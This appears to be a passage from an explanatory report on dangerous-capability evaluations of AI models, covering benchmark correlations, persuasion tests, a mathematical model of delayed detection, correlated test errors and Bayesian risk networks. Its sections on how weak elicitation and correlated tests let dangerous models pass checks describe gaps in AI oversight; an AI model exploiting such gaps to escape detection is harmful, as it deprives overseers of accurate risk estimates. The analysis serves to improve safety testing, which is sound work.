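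Why the scores rise together is less clear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations, that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at many tasks, or that the abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them at once. Epoch found a weak second pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well at computer-use tasks and worse at vision and maths. It treats this as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer could make a model dangerous by training it heavily in biology without changing its general score much.

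For dangerous capabilities, the evidence varies by subject. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' safety scores on weapons-related knowledge fell as their general capabilities rose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that more capable models made fewer mistakes when troubleshooting biological protocols. But the capability score in that comparison included other biology benchmarks, which alone would produce some of the relationship.

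Persuasion tests are much less consistent. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25. Scores on most tests of honest argument followed general capability, while scores on two of the three manipulation tests did not.

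Refusals explain part of this. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, and the more capable models often refused to manipulate. This lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. A weak correlation with general ability may therefore reflect refusals by the strongest models rather than a separate dangerous skill.

A model's willingness to do harm seems only weakly related to its general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

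Many of these comparisons also include too few models to be precise. *FUSE* (2026) ranked twelve models on dangerous knowledge and on how safely they responded, and found a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.88). On this evidence, the comparison within bands matters most for tests of technical knowledge, because their scores are the most likely to follow general ability.

### How late testers detect a crossing

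If models become more capable, testers may take time to notice that one has crossed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han model this delay in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A model's true level is hidden from the testers. The model always fails tests for levels above its own, and because the tests are imperfect, it may also fail tests for levels it has reached.

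The sensitivity function r(y) describes how good the tests are around level y. If a model is above a narrow slice of the scale with width Δ, the tests for that slice detect its ability with probability of about r(y) × Δ. Testers then report the highest level they detected. For that to be no higher than y, they must have missed the ability in every slice between y and the model's true level. Multiplying the probabilities of all these misses gives

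probability that the highest detected level is at most y = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to the true level

We find the probability of detecting a crossing by setting y to the capability threshold and subtracting the result from one. If r is constant and the model is a distance d past the threshold, this probability is 1 − e^(−rd).

Bova and colleagues compare two constant detection rates, one four times the other, with the threshold at level 5. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

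| | Rate of 2 | Rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection one level past the threshold | 86% | 39% |
| Chance of detection two levels past it | 98% | 63% |
| Chance of missing the crossing up to level 10 | Below 0.01% | 8% |
| Average lag if testers do detect it | 0.5 levels | 1.5 levels |

If models rose by one level every six months, the better tests would detect the crossing after about three months on average and the worse ones after about nine.

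The model also gives the bias, which is how far the highest detected level falls short of the true one on average. With a constant rate, the bias soon settles near 1/r, which is about half a level for the better tests and two levels for the worse ones.

Now suppose that testers haven't built good tests for the most severe dangers, and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. With the worse tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is

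exp(−[0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4]) = e^(−0.9) = 0.41

With the better tests, it is about 0.09. The worse tests now miss the crossing five times as often as before, yet their average lag falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27, because the average includes only detected crossings and many of the late detections have become misses. As a result, a developer who reported only the lag would appear to have improved.

If testers move all their effort to severe dangers, they can't see models approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers.

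The mathematical model assumes that tests never give false positives, so testers can only underestimate the danger. Without this assumption, reporting the highest level detected can also overestimate it. Suppose ten tests cover levels above an AI model's true level, and each has a 10% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one test will give a false positive, and testers will report a level the AI model hasn't reached.

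The single scale is also a strong assumption, since a model can be dangerous in cybersecurity and harmless in biology. Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions probably don't hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, but found it hard to infer r(y) from them. Their model is useful for seeing how a gap in testing delays detection, but we can't yet use it to estimate a particular developer's delay.

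*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, uses a separate set of ordered tests for each capability instead of putting all dangers on one scale. Irregular groups each capability's tasks by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which this rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Several combinations of capabilities may make a particular attack possible, and a model counts as a risk if it meets the requirements for any one combination. For example, the ability to write deceptive emails isn't enough to attack a large company's network autonomously, but it matters much more if the model can also move between computers on the network.

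### Flagging a model if either test does

Developers can also use several tests for the same capability. Suppose a developer has two tests, each with test A's error rates, and flags a model if either test flags it.

If the tests' errors are independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones, both tests miss a dangerous model with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the combined sensitivity is 0.99. Both tests clear a harmless model with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the combined false-positive rate is 0.19. If the tests always make the same errors, the sensitivity stays at 0.90 and the false-positive rate at 0.10.

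Real tests probably lie between these extremes. If the two verdicts have correlation ρ within each group, the probability that both tests miss a dangerous model is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, and the probability that both clear a harmless one is 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation within each group | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Two clearances divide the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 81 |
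| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.181 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.145 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |

With a correlation of even 0.1, two clearances reduce the odds by only slightly more than half the factor they would if the results were independent. A developer who wrongly assumed independence could therefore greatly overstate the evidence of safety.

The developer could instead flag a model only if both tests flag it. If the tests' errors are independent, this rule has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. At a prior of 1%, a model that both tests flag has a 45% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for a model flagged under the either-test rule.

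The either-test rule does worse here because it treats one flag and two flags alike. If the tests' errors are independent, two flags multiply the odds of danger by 81, while exactly one flag leaves the odds unchanged because it occurs with probability 0.18 for both dangerous and non-dangerous models. Publishing both verdicts lets readers distinguish one flag from two.

To measure the correlation between two tests' errors, testers have to look at dangerous and harmless models separately, and they have too few known positives to do this well. Checking how often the tests agree across all models isn't enough, because two tests with independent errors will often agree if the collection contains many clearly dangerous and clearly harmless models. For two such tests with test A's error rates, the correlation between verdicts is 0.64 at a base rate of 50% and 0.07 at a base rate of 1%.

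### Modelling dependence with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes assumptions about dependence explicit. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. When we learn the value of one node, we can update the probabilities of the others.

We could represent two tests of one capability with four nodes: whether the model is dangerous, whether the testers' methods can draw out its ability, and the two test results. Arrows run from each of the first two nodes to both results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the methods are too weak, in which case both tests clear every model. Otherwise, each test independently flags 95% of dangerous models and 10.5% of harmless ones. Overall, each test then flags dangerous and harmless models at roughly the same rates as test A.

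The probability that both tests clear a dangerous model is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.052

A harmless model has a 0.81 probability of passing both tests. Two clearances divide the odds of danger by about 15, compared with 81 if the errors were independent. A third clearance from the same kind of test would leave the factor at about 15, because weak methods are the main reason a dangerous model would pass both tests.

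The developer would learn more by checking its methods. Suppose the methods succeeded on a model known to be dangerous, and this lowered the chance that they were too weak from 5% to 0.5%. The original two clearances would then divide the odds of danger by about 107.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using much broader networks to decide when AI creates an intolerable cyber risk. They criticise companies for treating a model as safe below a capability threshold and risky above it, without giving probabilities. The final node in their network could give separate probabilities for low, medium, high and intolerable risk.

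The main example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal information or gain access to a system. One node represents an AI model's command of language and another represents email filtering. These and other nodes affect the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. Capability tests would inform some nodes, while expert opinion and data on attacks would inform others. Analysts could then see which change in an attacker's abilities or a company's defences would affect the risk most.

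Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks. They say there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs, and that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable. Industry reports may also exaggerate threats to sell products. The networks are hard to validate because no objective data sets show which risks are intolerable. They suggest a partial check, which is to give a network the information available before a new incident and see whether it would have predicted it.

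A network can also omit an important dependence. If our four-node example left out the node for the testers' methods, it would treat the two clearances as independent and again divide the odds by about 81. Before using a network to support a release decision, a developer should therefore ask outsiders to look for missing common causes and check the probabilities.
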